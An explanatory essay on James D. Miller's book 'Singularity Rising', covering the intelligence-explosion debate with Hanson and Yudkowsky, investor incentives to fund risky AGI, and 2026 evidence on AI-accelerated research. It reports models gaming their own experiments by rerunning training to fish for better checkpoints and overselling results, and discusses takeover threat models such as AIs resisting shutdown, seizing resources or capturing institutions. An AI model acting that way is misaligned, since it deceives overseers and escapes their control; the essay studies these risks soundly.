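# James D. Miller's "Singularity Rising" (2012): an economist on the intelligence explosion

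## What is "Singularity Rising", and how was it received?

In *Singularity Rising*, James D. Miller, an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts, asks what would happen to ordinary workers, investors and families if machines or people became far more intelligent than humans are today. BenBella published the book for general readers in October 2012, with the subtitle *Surviving and Thriving in a Smarter, Richer, and More Dangerous World*. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had described a future that growing computing power would make almost unrecognisable in his 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*. BenBella presented Miller's book as an answer to a question Kurzweil had left open, which was how such a future would affect jobs, families and wealth.

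### The author and the 2008 debate

Miller earned a law degree from Stanford in 1992 and a doctorate in economics from the University of Chicago in 1997, and he has taught at Smith College since 1996. Before this book he had written a guide to game theory and a microeconomics textbook. His 2016 CV lists well over a hundred columns, mostly on investing and politics. A few, such as "Robot Economics" (2003) and "A Thousand Chinese Einsteins Every Year" (2007), are early signs of his later interest in the book's subject. In 2008 he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who took the prospect of superhuman intelligence seriously.

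Late that year he joined a debate that clearly influenced the book. On the blog *Overcoming Bias*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued over whether an AI with general intelligence could improve itself very quickly, a process they nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, including a guest post by Miller on the economics of copied brains, "Billion Dollar Bots".

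Miller drew on both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson reviewed an advance copy of the book in *Miller's Singularity Rising* and noted that he gets a lot of coverage in chapter 13, on brain copies. In MIRI's *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* (2013), Miller said he saw a significant chance of a sudden jump in machine intelligence "in large part because of Eliezer Yudkowsky".

By then Miller was personally involved in the subjects he wrote about. He was a research adviser to MIRI and a member of Alcor, which freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them, and he was trying smart drugs, neurofeedback and brain-training games himself. In 2012 he also published a separate academic chapter on the incentives of firms that build advanced AI. Its subject overlaps with the book's, but it has its own assumptions.

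### What the words mean

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. Futurists borrowed the word to describe the pace of progress, and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised this use, according to Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*. In his 1993 essay *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge described science fiction writers who increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Their most careful extrapolations ended in something they could not know. In this sense, a singularity is a point at which machine or enhanced human intelligence changes civilisation beyond prediction.

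On a podcast about technology law, TWiT's *This Week In Law 244 (Transcript)* (2014), Miller defined the singularity slightly differently, as "a threshold in time in which vastly increased intelligence radically remakes civilization". His definition leaves out unpredictability, which suits an economist who wants to make predictions. It also covers more than AI, since brain implants or genetically selected children would count if they raised intelligence enough.

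Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. An AGI might set off an intelligence explosion. In the version that MIRI quotes from the book, a human-level AI searches its own source code for an improvement, builds a copy with the change, and tests whether the copy is smarter. If it is, the copy replaces the original and finds improvements that the original could not. The cycle repeats until it produces what Miller calls an "ultra AI", an AI far more intelligent than any human.

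An unfriendly AI is a powerful AI whose goals do not include human welfare, though it need not hate anyone. On the podcast, Miller gave the example of a superintelligence that wanted only to be good at chess and killed everyone to use their molecules as chess hardware. People often confuse power with unfriendliness. Hanson did so once in the 2008 debate, when he used "friendliness" to mean how far one competitor would dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that the word refers to an AI's final values and behaviour. By his definition, a mind stronger than every rival could still be friendly if it neither killed people nor ordered them around.

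An emulation is a computer copy of a particular human brain that thinks and works as the person would. Hanson calls such copies "ems". They offer a route to human-level machine intelligence without anyone working out how to program intelligence from scratch. Since software is cheap to duplicate, one good worker could be copied a million times.

### What the book covers

In *James Miller*, a podcast episode in which Miller looks back at his predictions, Razib Khan says the book's first third covers computing and AI, followed by a discussion of the biological improvement of human beings and a last section on the economic effects of a coming singularity. BenBella's description of the book highlights five possible scenarios. People merge with machines and become fantastically rich and nearly immortal. Billions of cheap AIs compete with human workers, pushing wages to almost nothing while investors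 grow rich. Businesses change their investment plans because they expect a period of intense creative destruction, in which new products and firms wipe out old ones. Inequality falls worldwide because technology makes up for the damage that poverty does to people's mental abilities. Finally, drugs that firms develop for Alzheimer's disease or to keep soldiers alert also raise everyone's IQ, which increases world economic growth.

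Several of these five scenarios could happen in the same decade, and the drugs would need no AI. Two of them have opposite effects on inequality, since cheap AI enriches the owners of capital while better-nourished and better-taught minds close the gap between countries. The investment scenario is the only one that requires no breakthrough, because it depends only on people expecting one. An economist can have something to say here even if the singularity itself is as unpredictable as Vinge thought, because firms and savers must decide what to do beforehand. BenBella's description accordingly offers career and investment advice for the time "on the way to the Singularity".

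Hanson noted that whenever Miller discusses emulations, he imagines a large economy with many of them, but whenever he discusses other AI, he imagines a single ultra AI. Miller does not explain why he leaves out a lone emulation that outgrows the world, or an economy of many competing AIs. The omission matters because an economy of emulations raises questions about wages and poverty, whereas a single ultra AI raises the question of survival. The book's labour economics and its account of catastrophe therefore assume different futures. Hanson's other main complaint, that an AI could not overtake the whole world within weeks, applies only to the future with a single ultra AI.

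### Likelihoods and dates

According to Hanson, Miller discusses several paths to superintelligence but doesn't say which he thinks are likely or when any of them might happen. He is still confident that one will happen eventually.

A singularity can be much more likely than any single path to it. Suppose, with numbers that are not Miller's, that AI, brain implants and genetic selection each had an independent, even chance of producing superhuman intelligence by some distant date. All three would fail with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight, so the chance of at least one success would be seven in eight. The weak point is the assumption of independence, since a great war or a worldwide slump in research would hit all three at once. Miller does make an exception for self-destruction. On the podcast he called a singularity almost certain "if we don't destroy ourselves first". He was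 also more willing to rank the paths there than in the book, and named a computer program as smart as a person as one of the most likely.

A confident prediction that something will happen eventually gives readers no reason to change their careers or savings plans unless it includes a date. The closest the book comes to one is Kurzweil's forecast of 2045. Hanson reports that Miller calls this forecast "robust" and gives readers personal advice as if something will happen in their lifetimes. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts that Kurzweil expects AI to match everything a human can do by 2029, and people to merge with machines and multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045. Kurzweil puts his own accuracy at 86 percent, but some independent estimates are much lower.

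Hanson does not give Miller's reason for the word "robust", but a believer in Moore's law could offer one. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to the summary of Technology Liberation Front's interview *James Miller on the economics of the singularity* (2012), Miller applies this trend to minds, arguing that brains are in essence organic computers and that progress in computing therefore points towards machines that surpass them. If computing power doubles every two years, even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power changes the predicted date little. A tenfold underestimate amounts to three and a third doublings, or less than seven years, and a thousandfold underestimate to about twenty years.

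That protects the date against one kind of error, but the doubling could still stop, or nobody might know what software to run on the finished hardware. Vinge had written that AI would probably have to wait for brain-scale hardware, but he had not treated that hardware as sufficient.

In the opening pages, Miller promises one concrete recommendation that "could radically improve your life", but he holds it back, saying it is so shocking that readers without the background might put the book down.

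### Reception

Five people endorsed Miller's book for the publisher, and all of them had some stake in its subject or its cause. Peter Thiel, the technology billionaire who co-founded the Singularity Summit, where Miller spoke, praised the book's insight into a future that would either boom or end in "an existential zero". Vinge, who had popularised the term "singularity", wrote that "there are things in this book that could mess with your head". Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute and interviewed Miller for MIRI the following year, called the book fun and interesting on "humanity's most important problem". Aubrey de Grey, a former AI researcher who works on the biology of ageing, welcomed it as an overdue general account. Natasha Vita-More chaired Humanity+, an organisation of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond human limits. These endorsements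 are good evidence that insiders thought Miller had represented them fairly, but not that he was right or would convince anyone else.

The reviews came from much the same circle. Peter Rothman reviewed the book in *Editor's Blog Review* for the transhumanist magazine *h+*, which had published several of Miller's articles. He found it a concise and nearly maths-free introduction that anyone with a high school education could follow, and he would rather have many newcomers start with Miller than with Kurzweil. But he wrote that readers who already knew the scene would recognise the book's views from MIRI and Yudkowsky's followers and find no surprises. He also warned that critics of those views would struggle with parts of it.

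One reader in an online discussion recommended the book to people who already knew the idea of a singularity, calling it "not exactly Earth-shattering" but saying it made points that were new to him. One was that belief in a singularity could itself be dangerous, because a nuclear power that thought a rival was about to finish a self-improving AI might attack first, even if it was wrong. In *James D. Miller on Singularity Rising*, the notes to an interview on his singularity blog, Nikola Danaylov (2013) judged Miller's future richer, more balanced and in some ways more utopian than Hanson's. He singled out Miller's idea of "honorable unemployment", a life without work that carries no shame.

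Hanson was friendly but unenthusiastic about the book. He thought it often read like Miller's economics textbook, with Miller usually content to explain common positions and the intuitions behind them. He credited Miller with some original arguments, chiefly about what private firms and investors would do if they expected an intelligence explosion. He doubted that the book would become very popular, because Miller was not famous and the writing was good but not at the level of a blockbuster.

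He seems to have been right about that. On Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, Miller's book has 165 ratings, of which 104 are four or five stars and 24 are one or two. The written comments are harsher than the ratings. One reader, Karl, complained that breakthroughs don't change the world instantly, since they need resources and meet friction as they spread. Hanson makes a similar argument at greater length. Another reader, Bernd, found the optimism naive and the moral thinking thin, and objected to judgements about race, sex and nationality. The essayist Gwern Branwen also posted a review there and later moved it to his own site.

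Newspapers and the book trade seem to have ignored the book. Outside the movement, it got attention through radio, podcasts and television. Miller's CV lists eighteen radio and podcast interviews between 25 October and 5 December 2012, from Vermont to Seattle, and he discussed the singularity on John Stossel's television programme in January 2013 and June 2014. Such interviews rarely test a book's arguments, and the host of a law podcast said on air that she had not read it.

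In the same episode, Miller also argued with an outsider, Stan Liebowitz, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, who was responding to Miller's spoken summary and not the book itself. Liebowitz said that Miller used "singularity" the way fundamentalists use "rapture", as a single moment after which everything is different. He expected a long process and was "pretty sure" that nobody taking part in the discussion would live to see its end. He thought chips might run into diminishing returns, with each improvement taking more effort than the last. He would change his mind if a computer could choose its own statistical methods and settle a new question, such as whether file sharing reduces record sales, without a person telling it which calculations to run. Yet he accepted that diminishing returns would only delay such machines. Both economists agreed when the host suggested that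 they differed only about timing, the matter on which Miller's book is least explicit.

In 2025 Scribd issued an audio edition of "Singularity Rising", read by Jonathan Beville. Shops sell it with the description from 2012, which still contains a misprint.

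## Could one AI outrun the rest of the world within weeks?

The only ultra AI in Miller's book comes from an intelligence explosion, in which a human-level AI transforms itself "in a period of weeks, days, or even hours", as Hanson quotes it. Miller claims both that the AI becomes enormously more intelligent in that time and that this gain makes it more powerful than everyone else put together. Hanson could not see how Miller's arguments led to the second claim.

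### The self-improvement loop

In the loop that MIRI quoted from the book, an AI tests changed copies of itself and hands over to any that are smarter. The loop begins with a human-level AI that "somehow" exists and wants to improve. A programmer could easily give the AI that goal. Because the AI makes each change in a copy, a bad change ruins only that copy.

Once an AI takes over the work of improving itself, the process differs from ordinary engineering because the researcher is also what improves. A programmer who makes a computer ten percent faster does not become smarter by doing so. Miller called intelligence "a reflective superpower" for this reason.

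But Miller's description of the loop doesn't determine how fast it runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first improvement takes 30 days. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole series fits into 60 days, however many improvements it contains, and the result is the explosion Miller describes. If every improvement takes 30 days, the AI makes about twelve a year. If each takes twice as long as the last, it makes three in the first year and finishes the fourth after about fifteen months. A smarter AI is better at finding improvements, but it has already used up the easy ones, and the speed depends on which effect is bigger.

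In 2013 Miller wrote that there is probably a threshold of intelligence beyond which an AI would undergo an intelligence explosion, provided it runs on "easily alterable and testable computer code". Today's leading models don't meet that condition well. Their abilities lie mostly in billions of numbers that training has set, and developers often have to train a new model, at great expense, to find out whether a change helps.

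### Three arguments for a timescale of weeks

Hanson found three arguments in the book for such a short timescale. One is that self-reproducing factories, built by nanotechnology on the scale of molecules, might double in number every hour. A gram of them would outweigh the Earth after about 92 doublings, or less than four days, if they didn't run out of material or energy first. But the doubling begins only once someone has designed a factory that works, and nothing in the argument limits how long the design takes. The argument is therefore a reason to think that an existing ultra AI could take over quickly, but not that a human-level AI could quickly become one.

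Miller also argues that on a scale of all possible minds, a chimpanzee is not far from John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. If so, a small difference in design can make a huge difference in ability, and there is no obvious reason for an AI's progress to stop at the human level. An AI that improved steadily would also spend only a small part of its development between chimp and genius. How long that took would depend on its pace, though, and evolution needed millions of years to cover much the same distance.

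The remaining argument is that evolution is a limited designer. It has trouble making several changes that are useful only together, and it has to build brains out of living tissue. An AI could redesign many parts at once and use materials and structures that evolution couldn't. This is a good reason to think that much better minds are possible and that some single steps towards them could be large. It is a weaker reason to think those steps would be fast, because although an AI might rearrange software in minutes, making a brain from a new material requires laboratories, suppliers and a factory.

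Together these arguments make a decent case that there is a lot of room above human intelligence and that an AI near the top could act fast. Whether one AI could outrun the world within weeks also depends on how quickly it could get from human level to near the top, and the book's only argument that this would be quick is the self-improvement loop.

### The Bond villain and the race against mankind

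Miller presents the opposing case fairly, reporting a comparison that Hanson made to him (pp. 215–216). Some James Bond villains own private islands where a small team invents weapons that no army has. This is implausible because developing weapons takes a lot of time and resources, and a few henchmen under an evil genius would not beat a major defence contractor. Miller then asks the reader to picture an innovation race between a single AI and all of humanity. For an intelligence explosion, the AI must "finish before humanity completes its next stride". Miller thinks a sufficiently smart AI could do that, but one only a bit brighter than von Neumann "would not have the slightest chance".

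This is a problem for the self-improvement loop, because a human-level AI starts at roughly the level where Miller gives it no chance. During its first few rounds of improvement, the rest of the world, including every competing AI laboratory, can still do more research than it can. The explosion therefore depends on those early rounds being quick, even though that is when the AI has the least advantage.

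Hanson had made a longer version of the case in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, where they argued over an imaginary company called UberTool. It uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and plans to expand suddenly once it can dominate most industries. The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968, along with video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart understood early that computers could help people build better computers, and he led a skilled team that worked on that. He never suggested that his team could take over the world, and it came nowhere near doing so. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders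 and users.

Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart and Miller's AI do differ in this way, since a better text editor helped Engelbart's engineers but didn't give them better brains. But this difference doesn't rebut the point about small insights unless one AI can find thousands of them by itself.

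Hanson expected leaks of information to limit how far one competitor could pull ahead, because rivals copy what they learn. He thought this explained why the winners in farming and industry were less dominant than the winner at the origin of life, which left no trace of any competing form. Yudkowsky agreed that leaks matter but added that an AI could seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

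In 2013, MIRI asked Miller about Hanson's criticism of Miller's separate academic chapter, which assumes that one firm builds the whole system and remakes the world overnight. Hanson expected a whole industry to build it instead, with each firm adding a small part. Miller still believed in a sudden jump, which he thought might take only days. But he conceded that an intelligence explosion would break sharply with all past technological development, so an "outside view", which means judging a case by how similar cases turned out, supports Hanson's verdict that Miller's assumptions were "quite extreme, and quite unlikely".

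Muehlhauser, the interviewer, thought Miller had conceded too much. Yudkowsky also had an outside view, based on the growth of brains in human evolution, which suggested an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser proposed treating each comparison as one model among several and combining them. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give human evolution relative to the history of technology, which is roughly what the two sides had disagreed about from the start.

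### Indifference, and the fear of a rival

The speed matters because an AI with the wrong goals might kill people without being hostile to them. In Miller's example, the chess-playing superintelligence killed everyone for their molecules. He set out the general reasoning in a later essay, *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026). One AI might want to cure cancer, another to make as many paperclips as possible and a third to calculate the digits of pi. All of them need computing power, energy and physical security, so they benefit from taking more resources and preventing anyone from shutting them down. Valuing human welfare gives an AI a reason to hold back, but an AI without that value would treat people as an obstacle or as raw material.

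If AI improves over several years, its makers can watch it, catch bad behaviour and try again. But if it goes from human level to ultra AI in a few days, the outcome depends on the goals it had at the start, which looks like a poor gamble. The forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that companies are not on track to align (give the intended goals to) an AI able to replace their best human researchers. They add that letting a misaligned one improve itself would leave people in an extremely bad position.

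Miller argues that mere belief in an intelligence explosion could provoke a nuclear strike. His argument applies even to governments that aren't reckless. If a government considered total defeat by a rival's AI twice as bad as a nuclear war (the ratio is invented), it would prefer the war once it put the chance of that defeat above one half.

A short timescale makes this worse. A government that expects AI to develop over years can send spies, negotiate or wait for better evidence, but one that expects the decisive step to take days has to act before there is much to see. So even if Hanson is right about the technology, there could still be a war because generals believed Miller. A related danger, according to an AI-generated abstract of Miller's book (weak evidence), is that military competition pushes countries to deploy unsafe AI in a hurry.

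The worry has since entered strategic debate. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered a government whose rival is close to superintelligence, the usual word now for what Miller called ultra AI. The government would not know what was coming, but it would know that it might soon be too late to act. Mowshowitz thought countries in that position might consider preventive action "up to and including outright war".

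### AI research in 2026

In 2012 nobody could check any of this, because no AI did AI research. By late 2026 there was some evidence, but most of it was about a whole company rather than a single AI working alone.

The most discussed study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing power and staff, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

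The comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process in Miller's loop. The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible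 that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A doubling sounds modest next to Miller's weeks, but it implies a far larger change in how quickly researchers work. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked this out. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress in AI comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better methods. If better methods alone are to double the overall pace, researchers must discover them perhaps two to three times as fast. Discovery in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour:

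rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computers, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra puts the speed-up in labour at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

That counts against Miller's timescale. If people who think, read and type ten times as fast make only twice the progress, something other than intelligence limits the work. In this model, the limit is the computers needed to test ideas. The formula can be extended beyond Cotra's own use of it. Fitting a year's discoveries into a week means raising the rate 52-fold, which takes about 2,700 times the labour on the same computers, before counting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Vast numbers of fast AI researchers might one day supply that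 labour, but the formula is crude and nobody has tested it anywhere near that scale.

METR's results concern gradual acceleration at a company full of people. An experiment by the research group Epoch AI comes closer to Miller's loop because the AI had to do the whole job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked them to invent a training technique. Epoch compared the results with a technique that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

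The way the models failed is more interesting for Miller's argument than their scores. When they got stuck, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and both models oversold their results in their write-ups. Miller's loop depends on an honest test of whether the copy is smarter. An AI that cheated on that test would replace itself with copies that were no better, while recording steady progress. However, the models had improved quickly over the previous year, and newer ones that already knew the human method did better, though they still fell short of it.

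The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the forecasts closest to Miller's. Lifland and colleagues write that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without, will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a great deal. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November. METR's estimate was the biggest single reason for the change, so the forecasts don't independently support that estimate.

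Even these forecasts stretch over months. A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which the group cites, reaches superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain the acceleration. Cotra's extrapolation also gives up to a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) recall in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the group's well-known scenario, AI 2027, had AI progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. In February they calculated that, at the slower pace they had measured by then, this would take from late 2027 to mid-2029.

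Nobody has observed a jump within weeks, and the best-known forecasters of an explosion mostly expect a slower one. This doesn't refute Miller, who claimed that an AI would take off after it passed a threshold. An AI that can't yet reinvent one training method has presumably not passed it, so the months before an explosion might look much like 2026.

The evidence on leaks is mixed. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers, and Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration is clear only when one counts the company's unreleased models. In this respect Anthropic is a little like UberTool, which kept its best improvements to itself. But Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. As Hanson said in 2008, a leader has trouble outrunning the world if its rivals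 can steal its work.

### Miller's later odds

Miller became gloomier. On Khan's podcast he gave a 10 percent chance that Kurzweil is right and people become immortal, and a 90 percent chance that AI pushes humanity aside as it consumes the available resources. Khan says they spoke more than 15 years after Miller began working out ideas that he was already presenting in 2008, which dates the conversation to about 2023 or later. The two figures add up to 100 percent and leave no chance that AI stalls, so they are best read as rough odds on how a singularity would end.

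The dates he gave there are harder to reconcile with the book. By Khan's account, Miller expected AI to surpass human intelligence by about 2030 and "nearly god-like" forms of it to emerge around 2050, a gap of about twenty years rather than weeks. Either he had come to expect AI to improve more slowly, or he thought the explosion would start long after AI reached the human level.

Miller had a stroke at 57. Afterwards he called himself a "doomer" in *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, a personal essay for the magazine *Aporia* in which he ties his illness to the fate of a technology he thinks threatens humanity. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which he published on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, was partly an effort to rebuild the intellectual life the stroke had disrupted. He wrote it with extensive help from AI and said he couldn't have produced it otherwise. In it he goes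 through thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and matches each with cases where something similar has already done serious harm.

Several of these cases suggest a new answer to the Bond villain objection. Hernán Cortés had only a small expedition, but he defeated the Aztec Empire with the help of subject peoples who resented its rule. Francisco Pizarro, with a few hundred Spaniards, captured the Inca emperor during a civil war, after disease had already weakened the population. Neither man won by inventing things faster than the society he conquered. On this view, an AI would need only to gain control of a few important institutions and turn people against one another, not to out-invent mankind.

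This is a better argument than any the book offers for the timescale of weeks, because it doesn't need the loop to run extraordinarily fast. But Miller chose analogies in which the newcomer won, so they can't show how often such attempts fail. Cortés's steel and gunpowder came from generations of European craftsmen, the kind of large community that Hanson thought innovation required. The conquests were also slow by the standards of an intelligence explosion. Cortés took the Aztec capital more than two years after landing. The East India Company, another of Miller's examples, traded for about a century and a half before it governed much of India.

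## Why would investors fund an AI that might destroy them?

Building a human-level AI takes a great deal of money, so whether anyone starts an intelligence explosion depends partly on what investors will fund. Hanson credited the book with two original arguments on this subject.

Private firms may spend too little on preventing the end of the world, because that kind of safety is a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they paid for it. A company will pay to stop its AI from giving customers bad advice, since bad advice loses sales. But if it removes a small chance that the AI kills everyone, nearly all the benefit goes to people who paid nothing for it. Courts normally reduce this problem by making firms pay for the harm they do. That fails for the largest harms, because a bankrupt firm can pay only what it has, and after an extinction nobody is left to sue.

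The other argument is that research could run short of funds, and development might slow down, just before an intelligence explosion that investors see coming. If they think that people without shares will gain or lose exactly as much as they do, they have no reason to buy shares. Someone who expects the AI to make everybody immortal, or to kill everybody, might as well spend the money now. But a government that wanted the AI as a weapon wouldn't stop funding it for this reason.

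### Riches or Foom

In his 2012 academic chapter, *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, Miller concludes from a simple model that investors may prefer the more dangerous of two projects. He explained the model to MIRI the following year.

In the model, a firm that tries to build an AGI has three possible outcomes. In Unsuccessful, it never builds one and its investors lose money. In Riches, it builds one and they become enormously wealthy. In Foom, it builds one but money soon loses its value, whether because the AI ends scarcity, creates a strange world without money, or exterminates humanity. Foom covers both the best and the worst results because shareholders are no better off than anyone else in either.

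Miller compared the investor's position to a bet on an asteroid that may destroy the Earth. You should be willing to bet everything you own that it will miss, because if you are wrong, the lost bet won't matter.

An invented example shows how this affects the choice between two research plans at an AI firm. A $100 stake in the firm pays $500 under Riches and nothing if the firm is Unsuccessful. An index fund, which holds a little of every large company, turns $100 into $105.

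| | Riches | Unsuccessful | Foom | Average payoff if money keeps its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10% | 90% | 0% | $50 |
| Plan B | 10% | 10% | 80% | $250 |

Under Plan A, the stake is worth 10 percent of $500, or $50, and nobody who could have $105 from the index fund will buy it. Plan B has the same chance of Riches, but most of its failures are now Fooms. Money keeps its value in only 20 cases out of 100, and in half of those the investor receives $500. An investor who ignores the other 80 cases, because no investment is worth anything in them, values the stake at $250:

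value of the stake = $500 × chance of Riches ÷ (chance of Riches + chance of Unsuccessful)

Riches is no more likely under Plan B than under Plan A. Plan B only replaces most of the outcomes investors would regret with outcomes in which they can't regret their choice. With these numbers, the firm is a better investment than the index fund once the chance of Foom exceeds about 52 percent.

The formula also fits the slowdown Miller describes in the book. If investors come to believe that any AGI the firm builds will lead to Foom, they will put the chance of Riches at zero, consider their stake worthless and stop investing.

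The result depends on strong assumptions. Investors must believe the odds, and they must already have decided to invest their money rather than spend it. Above all, each of them must treat the chance of Foom as fixed, like the path of an asteroid.

### The mine and the Balrog

Muehlhauser challenged that last assumption. He argued that investors can refuse to fund a dangerous project and urge others to refuse, and that the project won't kill anyone if nobody funds it.

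Miller answered with a story about a mine that probably contains mithril, the precious metal in Tolkien's novels. Digging might wake a Balrog, a demon that would destroy civilisation. The mine's fundraiser tells a worried investor that plenty of others don't believe in Balrogs, and that the mine doesn't depend on any one person's money. Even if this expedition fails, some country will eventually want the mithril for its army. Since the investor will face the danger anyway, he might as well share in the profits. According to Miller, when weighing the danger, a selfish investor considers only how much his own money changes the likelihood that the firm will destroy mankind, not how high that likelihood is.

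One investor's money can change the risk by a tiny amount. Suppose that Plan B needs $10 billion, that each dollar adds equally to its 80 percent risk, that every Foom is deadly, and that the investor values his own life at $10 million. Investing $100 then raises his risk of death by eight in a billion, which costs him eight cents. In return he expects to gain $29, because he beats the index fund by $145 in the one case in five where money keeps its value. But his $100 adds the same risk for eight billion other people, which costs them $640 million at the same value per life, so the public-good problem applies here too.

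The usual way to fund a public good is for governments or donors to pay for it. In an interview with Emerj, *A Wealthier, Healthier Society through Increased Automation?*, Miller favoured spending more on AI safety. He thought slowing the technology down would be much harder, because if the United States stopped developing faster chips, another country such as China would develop them.

In the chapter's strangest claim, Miller says a firm might deliberately make its software incompatible with a "friendly AGI framework", a design meant to keep an AI's goals in line with human welfare. He wrote in a footnote that a firm might still adopt such a framework if it made failure less likely and didn't guarantee that a Foom the firm created on purpose would be utopian. The guarantee seems to be the problem, because managers who could safely produce a utopia might do that instead of earning profits,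 and people who had never invested would enjoy it equally. Investors would foresee this and keep their money. By making a safe utopia impossible, a firm reassures them that it will aim for Riches.

### Who controls the firm

In a comment printed with Miller's chapter, Hanson accepted the argument that share prices reflect returns only in worlds where money keeps its value, even though people also care about the other worlds. But he wished Miller had found market failures in circumstances less extreme than one firm remaking the world overnight.

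Miller had imagined a public firm, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, but Hanson thought a private firm was more likely to attempt an ambitious and risky AI project. By his figures, private firms made 54.5 percent of American business investment in 2007 and seemed 3.5 times as responsive to new opportunities as public firms. In 83.2 percent of private firms, the manager is a controlling shareholder, and Hanson expected such a person to take account of outcomes in which money loses its value.

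In the example, an investor who supplies half of the $10 billion raises his own risk of death by 40 percentage points, and no likely profit makes up for that. But he still has no selfish reason to count the other eight billion lives, and he can still believe that someone else will dig if he doesn't.

Bayesian Investor's *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a review on an investor's blog, raised the more practical concern that small investors can rarely tell an AI project that might end in Foom from one that will merely make some people rich. The firm might hide the project or lie about it, and even accurate reports would sound much like reports of projects that had gone nowhere.

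### Anthropic, OpenAI and their lenders

In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus that American companies must file before they first sell shares to the public. In it, the company warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that risks take up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages. The company also warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry. According to a chart in Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), the risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

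Anthropic's IPO filing warns investors about extinction, but they may not believe the warning, because companies list remote dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. If Miller is right, the warning should also do little harm to the share price, since extinction would ruin every other investment too. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else and argued that AI needs a second prospectus to cover them.

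Anthropic also blurs Hanson's distinction, because it plans to sell shares to the public while its founders keep control. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long Term Benefit Trust, which shares in governing the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, so he has considered such outcomes, as Hanson expected of an owner in control.

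Anthropic is building the technology anyway. In Mowshowitz's reading, it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. This is close to the argument for opening the mine, except that the people making it believe the danger is real. They may sincerely think that careful people should build the technology first, a motive that Miller's model leaves out.

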